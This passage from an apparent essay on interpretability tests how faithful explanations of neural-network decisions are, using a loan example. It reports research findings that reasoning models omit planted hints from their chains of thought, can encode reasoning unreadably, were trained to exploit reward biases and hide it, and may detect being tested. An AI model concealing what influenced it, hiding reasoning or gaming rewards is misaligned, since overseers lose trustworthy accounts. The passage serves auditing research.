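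The same idea gives a rough check for compatibility. One version of the lender's network had a unit for "income or clean history" and another for "both". An account based only on the sum of the two units is compatible with one that lists them separately, because anyone with the two values can add them. The consultant's $H + P$ fails this check. Two applicants with unlisted postcodes, one with only an income and the other with only a clean history, have the same $I + H$ but different values of $H + P$, so nobody can calculate $H + P$ from what the network stores.

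Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they answer the same question at the same level of simplification but either propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The consultant's account and the true one propose different algorithms. Two engineers who agree that the network stores $I + H$ but disagree about which units store it place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

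Patching settled the dispute with the consultant. To find out whether tests usually settle such disputes, researchers can study a network small enough for them to check nearly every candidate interpretation.

### Nearly every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then searched for explanations using both of the usual methods.

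The circuit-first search began with every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output. The researchers ran each one with the rest of the network removed and kept those that made no errors. They then interpreted each remaining circuit by listing, for each neuron, every way to divide its activations into 0 and 1 so that the neuron acted as a logic gate on the neurons before it.

The algorithm-first search began with formulas for XOR. For each formula, the researchers tried assigning its intermediate steps to every possible group of neurons. They kept the assignments for which every swap of activations had the effect the formula predicted.

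The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or about 45,500 in total. In the other search, the researchers tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each formula. They then repeated the experiment under other conditions, using up to 56 formulas for XOR.

| Change | Circuit-first search | Algorithm-first search |
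|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons each | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Network learns up to four tasks at once | Fewer explanations | Fewer explanations |
| Noise added to the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Less balanced training data | More in total, fewer per circuit | No significant change |
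| Training continues to a very low error | Little change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

In the experiment on network size, fewer than 2 per cent of networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first totals are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save computing time. Learning more than four tasks brought no further significant reduction.

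These networks are tiny, so Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger one to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Each of these can be combined with the intact earlier layers, so the full network must have at least as many. They accept that large language models might behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

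### When the mapping does the work

An algorithm-first search needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. For large networks, researchers usually train one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

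- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the correct outputs for the task.

Most of these are plausible for real networks. The second, for example, almost surely holds for a newly initialised transformer if one ignores rounding.

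Suppose the first stage of the lender's network also keeps a faint trace of each entry, so that all eight forms produce different activations. A complicated mapping can then identify the form from the trace, calculate $H + P$ and output the result as the network's stored value. When somebody swaps in a new value, the mapping can compute the decision that the consultant's account predicts and select activations that make the network produce it. The account would then predict all 64 swaps correctly, instead of 40, even though the mapping, not the network, adds history and postcode.

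The experiments went beyond the proof by including models that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm chooses based on the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear mapping, this algorithm achieved a perfect score even on models with random weights.

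A natural reply is to allow only linear mappings, in which each variable is a weighted mixture of activations. Under this restriction, the test behaved as a sensible test should. The score came close to perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pre-trained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, but it cites small recurrent networks that do. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but it might be wrong for a particular variable. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

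Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new inputs. The non-linear mapping did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs.

Even a linear mapping can make a model appear to use information that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. The model also has a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman and has no effect on anything. A linear mapping can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb. Copying the combined value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then pushes the verb towards "are", as if the model used gender to choose the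 verb.

The trick resembles the patching illusion in the previous section, but that illusion used a pathway dormant in normal runs. Here, the direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary sentences, so checking for dormant pathways wouldn't reveal the mistake. The researchers also found such false features in real models when testing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, even with linear mappings.

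### Different analysts, different circuits

Auditors also have to choose their methods. Earlier work showed that the choice of ablation affects how faithful a circuit appears. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices together, including how to rank connections, what to replace ablated parts with, how to measure success and how large a circuit to accept. Every option came from published software. The model was GPT-2 small, an early language model, and the task was again to name the recipient.

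Mahale fixed the plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of them, the rule for choosing the circuit's size admitted no circuit. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 circuits into a short statement about which layers did most of the work and how widely the circuit spread. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the chance that two analyses give different statements is

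$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

The disagreement was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, at 41.1 per cent, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next, at 28.5 per cent, attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same measure of success reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 per cent. Leaving size out of the statements and comparing only circuits of equal size reduced it to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The method therefore finds something real, but two competent analysts could still easily contradict each other.

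Mahale tested whether the circuits were just different samples of one mechanism by checking whether they succeeded on the same sentences. The circuits weren't interchangeable. Two of them agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, about what one would expect by chance from their overall accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement).

That answers the objection, but it also weakens the case that GPT-2 has many good explanations. The smallest circuits, which made up a third of the sample, chose the right name only about half the time. A circuit that does no better than guessing is a weak candidate for explaining how the model succeeds. The study shows that a claim based on a circuit means little without the settings behind it, though it covers only one model and one task.

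### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Researchers often make the more modest claim that a certain group of neurons matters to an answer. For example, researchers at the company Goodfire gave a language model a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", but after they removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba", the main character. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons would work as well. He used smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons so he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

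His main study used three pre-trained models with between 1 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. One of his own two-step questions asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He took activations from a run on the first step alone, which asks who the main character is, and patched them into the run on the full question. He counted the answer as flipped if the model gave "Simba" a higher score than "Scar". He treated the other questions the same way.

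| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

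Separate subsets were common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the right answer's lead was small, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was large. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

His other study gives reason for caution about what such groups represent. In a model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

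Yavuz reaches a milder conclusion than Méloux and colleagues, who found rivals in nearly every search of their networks. In Yavuz's networks, some answers had separate sufficient groups and others didn't, at least among the 12 neurons tested. Two groups that can each flip an answer also aren't rival algorithms, because both can be sufficient at once, like two of Ana's sufficient pairs. Finding a second group shows that the first isn't indispensable, but either can still change the answer.

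### Do the rivals really conflict?

Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted also conflict less than the totals suggest. They list the results for one XOR network in full. Four formulas passed the algorithm-first search, and the first two were

$$\neg(A \land B) \land (A \lor B) \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\big((A \land B) \lor \neg(A \lor B)\big).$$

These two formulas describe the same procedure with the labels 0 and 1 swapped on the intermediate steps, and they passed the tests on the same neurons. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so the four algorithms reduce to two.

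The circuit-first search gave 24 readings of one circuit in this network. In half of them, a certain neuron is on when neither input is true, and in the other half it is on unless both are. The neuron's activation is above 0.693 when neither input is true, between 0.230 and 0.693 when one is, and below 0.230 when both are. Its activation therefore indicates roughly how many inputs are true, much as the lender's first stage does, and the two kinds of reading divide this scale at different points. They conflict only because the search allowed each neuron just two values.

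Other interpretations conflict only over what the output neuron would do with a combination of values that never occurs in normal use. The circuit-first search checked them only against ordinary inputs. Patching in that combination could decide between them.

If the interpretations differ only in naming or detail, they are one explanation in different words, and we can fairly call it the explanation. Some conflicts would remain, though, because in the same XOR network the formulas also passed with different neurons in the same role. It is still unclear where the network carries out that step.

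### Claiming only what the survivors share

Interpretations that disagree about where steps are computed can still agree on the role of some neurons. The four formulas passed with 12 assignments of steps to neurons, and in all 12 the same neuron indicates whether both inputs are true. An auditor could report that neuron's role and leave the rest undecided. Similarly, Yavuz confirmed four different subsets of four neurons that made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba", and all four subsets included the same two neurons.

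Reporting only what the surviving accounts share is the safest response when the stakes are high, but it depends on the list of candidates. If the search left out the true account, all the survivors could share a mistake. Only the shared part deserves to be called "the explanation", and it may explain only part of the decision, or too little to answer the question. If the surviving accounts of a loan decision agreed only that the network uses all three inputs, Ben would learn almost nothing.

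### Asking for simplicity and unification

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is simpler or explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want interpretability researchers to do this systematically. They were responding partly to two published accounts of the same model on the same task that proposed inconsistent mechanisms. Their framework lists explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give the most weight to three:

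- Simplicity can mean positing few entities, having a short description or being the output of a short program.
- Fruitfulness is success in predicting data that nobody had when they devised the explanation.
- An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit improves $\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$, where $k$ measures complexity.

By the last virtue, an account is worse if it needs exceptions to fit the results. The consultant's account gets 24 of the 64 swaps wrong. He could add an exception for each and match every result, but his account would then be much longer than the true one, which needs no exceptions.

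Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, which measures how much better an explanation predicts several observations together than one at a time:

$$\mathrm{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right].$$

They judge that circuit explanations do well on accuracy and falsifiability but badly on unification, because researchers usually study one task at a time. They prefer compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation to prove that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to use this method to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

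The virtues can rule out contrived accounts, but they don't guarantee that only one account will remain. The three kinds of simplicity may rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure. Two accounts can both be hard to vary, since each only has to be better than its own close variants. Two engineers who place $I + H$ in different units have equally simple accounts. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits also didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account.

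Trained networks also may not be simple. The true account of the network in the previous section, for example, is longer because of its backup unit. An auditor can use these virtues to pick the best available explanation, but needs a further test before calling it the true one.

### Accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic response, which is to stop requiring a unique explanation. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, and more than one explanation can do that. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them.

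An experiment can usually distinguish rival interpretations of a network. The network's owner can set any activation to any value, and two interpretations that attribute the same step of a computation to different units usually imply different results for at least one such change. Testing that change is better than accepting both interpretations, but it may be hard to find because the number of possible interventions grows very quickly with the size of the network.

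Accepting both interpretations is reasonable when their remaining differences don't affect the task. An engineer who has to remove the postcode's influence can use either one if both identify the same connection to cut and cutting it works. Both are then good enough explanations for that purpose, though neither is the definitive explanation of how the network decides.

Having several conflicting accounts that pass the same tests is much less satisfactory for someone who wants to contest a decision, because a lender could give Ben the one that makes the lender look best. Mahale proposes making analysts declare all the settings they could defend and publish the share of those settings that lead to the same statement. Under the loosest standard he considered, at least 80 per cent would have to agree before anyone could file the statement with a regulator, but for GPT-2 only 41.1 per cent did.

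## Explanations written by the model itself

Analysts wrote the rival accounts of GPT-2 and the XOR networks, but a language model can also write an account of its own decision. Suppose the lender gives its forms to a language model, which refuses Ben and writes a fluent paragraph about his poor repayment history.

The way to test whether a written explanation is faithful depends on how it was produced. The model may have written it before deciding, as a chain of thought, or after deciding, when asked for its reasons. Or a second model may have produced it by translating the first model's activations into English.

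| Text | Causally connected to the decision if | True if |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | changing the text would change the decision | the factors and steps in it are the ones that led to the decision |
| Reasons given afterwards | whatever caused the decision also influenced the writing of the reasons | the factors it names caused the decision |
| Description of an activation | the activation influenced both the description and the decision | the activation plays the part that the description gives it |

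A text can meet either condition without the other. If the model gives every refused applicant the same paragraph about repayment history, the paragraph has no connection with Ben's refusal but may still be true of it.

### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model chooses each token after processing everything it has written so far, so a chain of thought can help cause the answer that follows it. Researchers test whether it did by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young (2026) summarises in *Lie to Me*, cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. Claude models' answers depended on the chain much more on some tasks than on others. If an answer stays the same after such changes, the model may have settled on it first and written the chain only to justify it, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls post-hoc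 reasoning.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the more freely one can alter a step without affecting the conclusion, the more trivial the step is. This rule works badly when a decision has more causes than it needs. Deleting a line about Ana's income would not change her approval, because her history and postcode are sufficient, but her income was not trivial. A model may also correct a mistake inserted into a step, so the conclusion can stay the same even if the step matters.

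Even when the answer depends on the text, a reader may misunderstand the text. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in a chain of thought in a way people cannot read. In Ben's case, the chain could discuss his history while its choice of words carried information about his postcode. For some tasks, Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model translate the question into a program, which a computer then runs. The program produces the answer, but the model's reasons for writing it still need explaining, and many open-ended questions cannot be translated this way.

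### Planting a hint

Researchers can also plant a known cause to find out whether a chain of thought leaves it out. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. The experiment now usually has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
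2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how many of the new chains of thought mention the hint's influence.

Suppose a lender's language model approves an application but rejects the same application when someone adds a note saying the branch manager would reject it. If the model's chain of thought for the rejection mentions only the applicant's history, it omits the note that changed the decision.

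Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, ran the experiment on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern, information in the question's metadata and a way to exploit the grading. According to Young, hints that had influenced the answer appeared in Claude's chains of thought in only 25 per cent of cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it. Rewarding the models for correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When a model was trained to exploit hints for reward, the hints appeared in less than 2 per cent of its chains.

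In March 2026, Young extended the experiment to twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint's influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. The rate averaged 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to a user's opinion and 35.5 per cent for consistency hints.

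These rates are less precise than they look, because somebody has to decide what counts as mentioning an influence. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it in their answers, but the counts don't establish suppression, since an answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning and leaves out most of it. Still, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

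The experiment also works only on models that follow hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models follow them less often, so the test has fewer cases to examine. A model that ignores every planted hint could still leave out the real causes of its ordinary answers.

### Omitted causes and false ones

Ben's refusal has two but-for causes, his history and his postcode. A letter that gives only his history as the reason is incomplete, but he could still act on it successfully. He could not do so with a letter that gives his debts as the reason, because that reason is false.

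*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if it omits a causally important factor or misdescribes how the factors relate. Its four requirements for faithfulness are causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. To tell the two apart, the researchers generated 128 chains for each question and estimated how often at least one of $k$ chains would mention the hint. When the hint was attributed to a professor, the rate for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, rose to almost 0.9 with 16 chains, while the rates for the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was black squares or metadata, extra chains made little difference.

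The contrast between hints suggests that models can readily put some influences into words and not others. But a rate of 0.9 is possible even when individual chains rarely mention the hint. If each had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 independent chains would do so 89 per cent of the time. Ben receives one chain, and the fact that another might have mentioned the branch manager's note doesn't make his more informative.

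A chain of thought that omits the hint can still be accurate about the later causes of the answer. The hint may have influenced which steps the model wrote, and those steps may then have led to the answer. Alternatively, the hint may have determined the answer directly, without the steps affecting it, in which case the chain presents false causes. The transcript could be identical in both cases. One way to tell them apart would be to give the model the finished chain without the hint, alter its steps and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

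Either way, the chain doesn't explain why the model changed its answer when the hint was added. Leaving out a cause is different from giving a false one, but it can be just as bad for someone asking about that cause.

### Reasons given after the answer

People's accounts of their own decisions have similar problems. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements and rely on general beliefs about how such judgements are made. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which the researchers could tell because they had a separate record of the choice. Šekrst and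 Geld do not conclude that all self-reports are worthless, and draw on Ericsson and Simon's later distinction between reports of information that people attended to during a task and explanations that require further inference.

Mayne and colleagues set aside how a model produces its reasons and ask whether the reasons help anyone predict what it will do. They give a second model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer and a related question. The predictor guesses how the first model will answer the related question, and then guesses again after seeing the first model's explanation. If $A_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them, the score is

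$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Misleading explanations give a negative score.

The study covered 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Most of the questions came from real records, and the cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Perfect prediction was impossible because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, which scored 35.6 per cent, a predictor given the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8 per cent.

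About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes the explanation by substituting explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Qwen 3 family, for example, the gain was 34.2 per cent with their own explanations and 31.2 per cent with others'. Mayne and colleagues take this difference, which is consistent across families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. However, explanations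 from other families still delivered about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Using real records avoids absurd test cases but keeps the correlations between inputs. In the second lender's records, for example, the postcode always matched the history, so an explanation that cited the postcode would get the same score as one that cited the history, even though the model used only the history.

### Did the cause reach the explanation?

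Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, objects that behavioural evidence cannot show how a model arrived at its explanation. When a model explains an answer it has already given, it carries out a new computation, which may draw on whatever produced the answer or may construct a plausible explanation from the question and answer alone. If the explanation omits a known cause, that cause may have played no part in the new computation, or it may have influenced the wording without being mentioned. The same uncertainty affects the results of Mayne and colleagues, because a model could construct an explanation that helps with prediction, as an outsider can.

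In Eftekharizadeh's own experiment, each of 2,116 questions had an added sentence stating that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Adding the sentence raised the rate at which the three main models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, the models attributed their answers to the expert in 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of cases. The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

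Further tests examined the models' activations while they wrote their explanations. One test patched activations from the answering run into the explaining run, which changed a measure of the explaining run's output by 0.194. Patching in activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert named. Another test found a direction in the activations that predicted the named option very accurately, and intervened along it. This had a clear effect in Llama-3.2-3B, but intervening along a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of it.

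A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure. Eftekharizadeh warns against relying on this result because the real and control interventions altered the activations by different amounts. Changing the expert's option also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so either change could have produced the effect. The failures don't prove that the cause played no part in the explanations. It could have acted through activations that nobody tested, though such influence has not been established.

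This does not make the positive results of Mayne and colleagues wrong. If the model's explanation is that a clean history would have got Ben the loan, he can check by submitting an altered form, whether the explanation drew on the model's earlier computation or was a guess. The difference matters when nobody can check the reasons separately, because Ben would not be justified in trusting a guess.

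### Translating activations into text

A more direct approach starts from the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and describes it in English. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together, rewarding the verbaliser when the prediction is close to the original activation.

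Let $h$ be an activation, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation. The share of variance recovered is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}.$$

The score is 0 for guessing the average every time and 1 for perfect reconstruction. Training brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude models in the study.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone brings the share of variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4.

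In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the verbaliser's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. One resulting line compared the character's hunger to that of "a ferocious mouse".

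The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were strange or incoherent. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan. The edit may have succeeded simply because adding "mouse" to an activation makes a model more likely to write "mouse". To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which the prompt asked for an odd number but also stated a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit contained no number. The researchers caution that the behaviour was brittle and did not seem to recur on the public version of the model.

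The researchers also supported their other findings with separate evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began. This led the team to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, the model ignored a calculator's wrong result, 492, and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this.

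A harder test used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward system and to conceal this, so the right answer was known, as with a planted hint. Automated auditors with access to the descriptions could identify the hidden objective without seeing the training data behind it. The result depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later one did not name the objective.

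Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. Statements were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it may also infer things the activation doesn't contain. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and recommend checking them by other methods.

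### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation correctly but be wrong about what the activation does. For Ben, the first stage of the lender's two-stage network stores 1. If this is described as "the stored value is 1, and the network uses it to guess the applicant's age", a reconstructor can recover the 1 perfectly from the first half, even though the second half is false. Reconstruction is therefore not a severe test of the description, because it could not reveal a mistake that a severe test probably would.

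Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false statements on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld point out that this is what we would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close the wording comes to the activation, rather than to whether it is true. All the deleted statements were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any statement about what an activation does.

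Evidence from related systems supports the objection. Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle worked, not that the descriptions were good. In artificial tests where the truth was known, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that verbalisers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in their own systems, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. That makes a code based on exact wording unlikely, but reconstruction could still depend on false statements, since these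 can survive translation.

The truth of these explanations is also harder to judge than the truth of a statement about the input. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The paper calls this description implausible rather than false, because it might reflect something in the model's computation.

The dispute matters most for states that nobody can observe directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. Descriptions mentioned tests more often in evaluations than in ordinary coding sessions, and usually less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Adding or subtracting a direction associated with testing also changed how often descriptions mentioned tests, as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks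 the difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it could represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested. They conclude that independent verification is missing where auditors most need it. That may be too pessimistic, because researchers could rule out some of the alternatives by varying a prompt's format separately from other evidence that it is a test.

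Šekrst and Geld would keep the method, but they suggest editing each statement about an activation's role and running both versions through the reconstructor, as in the rabbit experiment. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the statement. If it changes, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the statement implies. Until then, Šekrst and Geld would record the statement separately, as a hypothesis. For Ben, "the stored value is 1" could go straight into the report, but "the network uses it to decide the loan" would have to wait for that last test.

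## What a person must be able to understand and do with an explanation

A statement such as "the stored value is 1" can be true and pass every test but still be useless to Ben. A complete record of the weights and activations behind his refusal would include every cause inside the network, but he couldn't understand it if the network were large.

The lender has to leave out nearly all of the record to turn it into an explanation. It also has to add what the numbers lack, such as names for what they represent, the alternative outcome Ben has in mind and the range of cases the account covers. Both steps can go wrong. Omissions may make the account misdescribe the model, and even a true account may give its reader a false belief.

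### Faithful highlights that mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg found examples of true but misleading accounts in models designed to explain themselves. A select-predict model has two parts. The selector marks some of the words in a text, and the predictor sees only those words and makes the decision. If $x$ is the text and $m_s(x)$ is a mask with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for each of the others, the decision is

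$$m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) \odot x),$$

where $m_p$ is the predictor and $\odot$ removes the unmarked words. Researchers have generally accepted the marked words as a faithful interpretation, because the predictor provably had nothing else to go on.

Two loan clerks could work in the same way. The first reads an applicant's covering letter and passes one sentence to the second, who approves or refuses the loan. The first clerk may already have decided, and may signal the result by choosing a sentence from the top half of the letter for an approval and from the bottom half for a refusal. The second clerk then doesn't need to read the sentence, but an applicant who sees it will assume that the first clerk looked for what mattered and the second judged it on its content.

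Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, meaning one that carries information in a form its readers would not expect. To check whether it could happen in practice, they trained a classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask alone, without the words. They tested methods by Lei and colleagues (2016) and Bastings and colleagues (2019), as well as FRESH (2020), which trains the selector and predictor separately. The test data included SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences with two possible labels, and AG News, a collection of news stories with four.

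| Accuracy in predicting the decision from the mask alone | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Lei and colleagues | 59.7% | 41.4% |
| Bastings and colleagues | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| FRESH | 52.2% | 35.4% |

The pattern of highlighting therefore carries some information about the decision, though very little for FRESH on SST-2. This does not show that the predictor uses the pattern. If reviewers tend to put their complaints at the end, a selector that simply marks complaints will produce different patterns for good and bad reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores the pattern. A direct test would be to move the same marked words to different positions and check whether the decision changes.

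A highlight can also mislead without any code. In an invented example, a reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned that the word "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it predicts "negative". Its training also rewarded it for choosing the words people highlight, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore sends only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The predictor saw only that word, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision, so anyone who disputed it would waste their time arguing about "disappointed".

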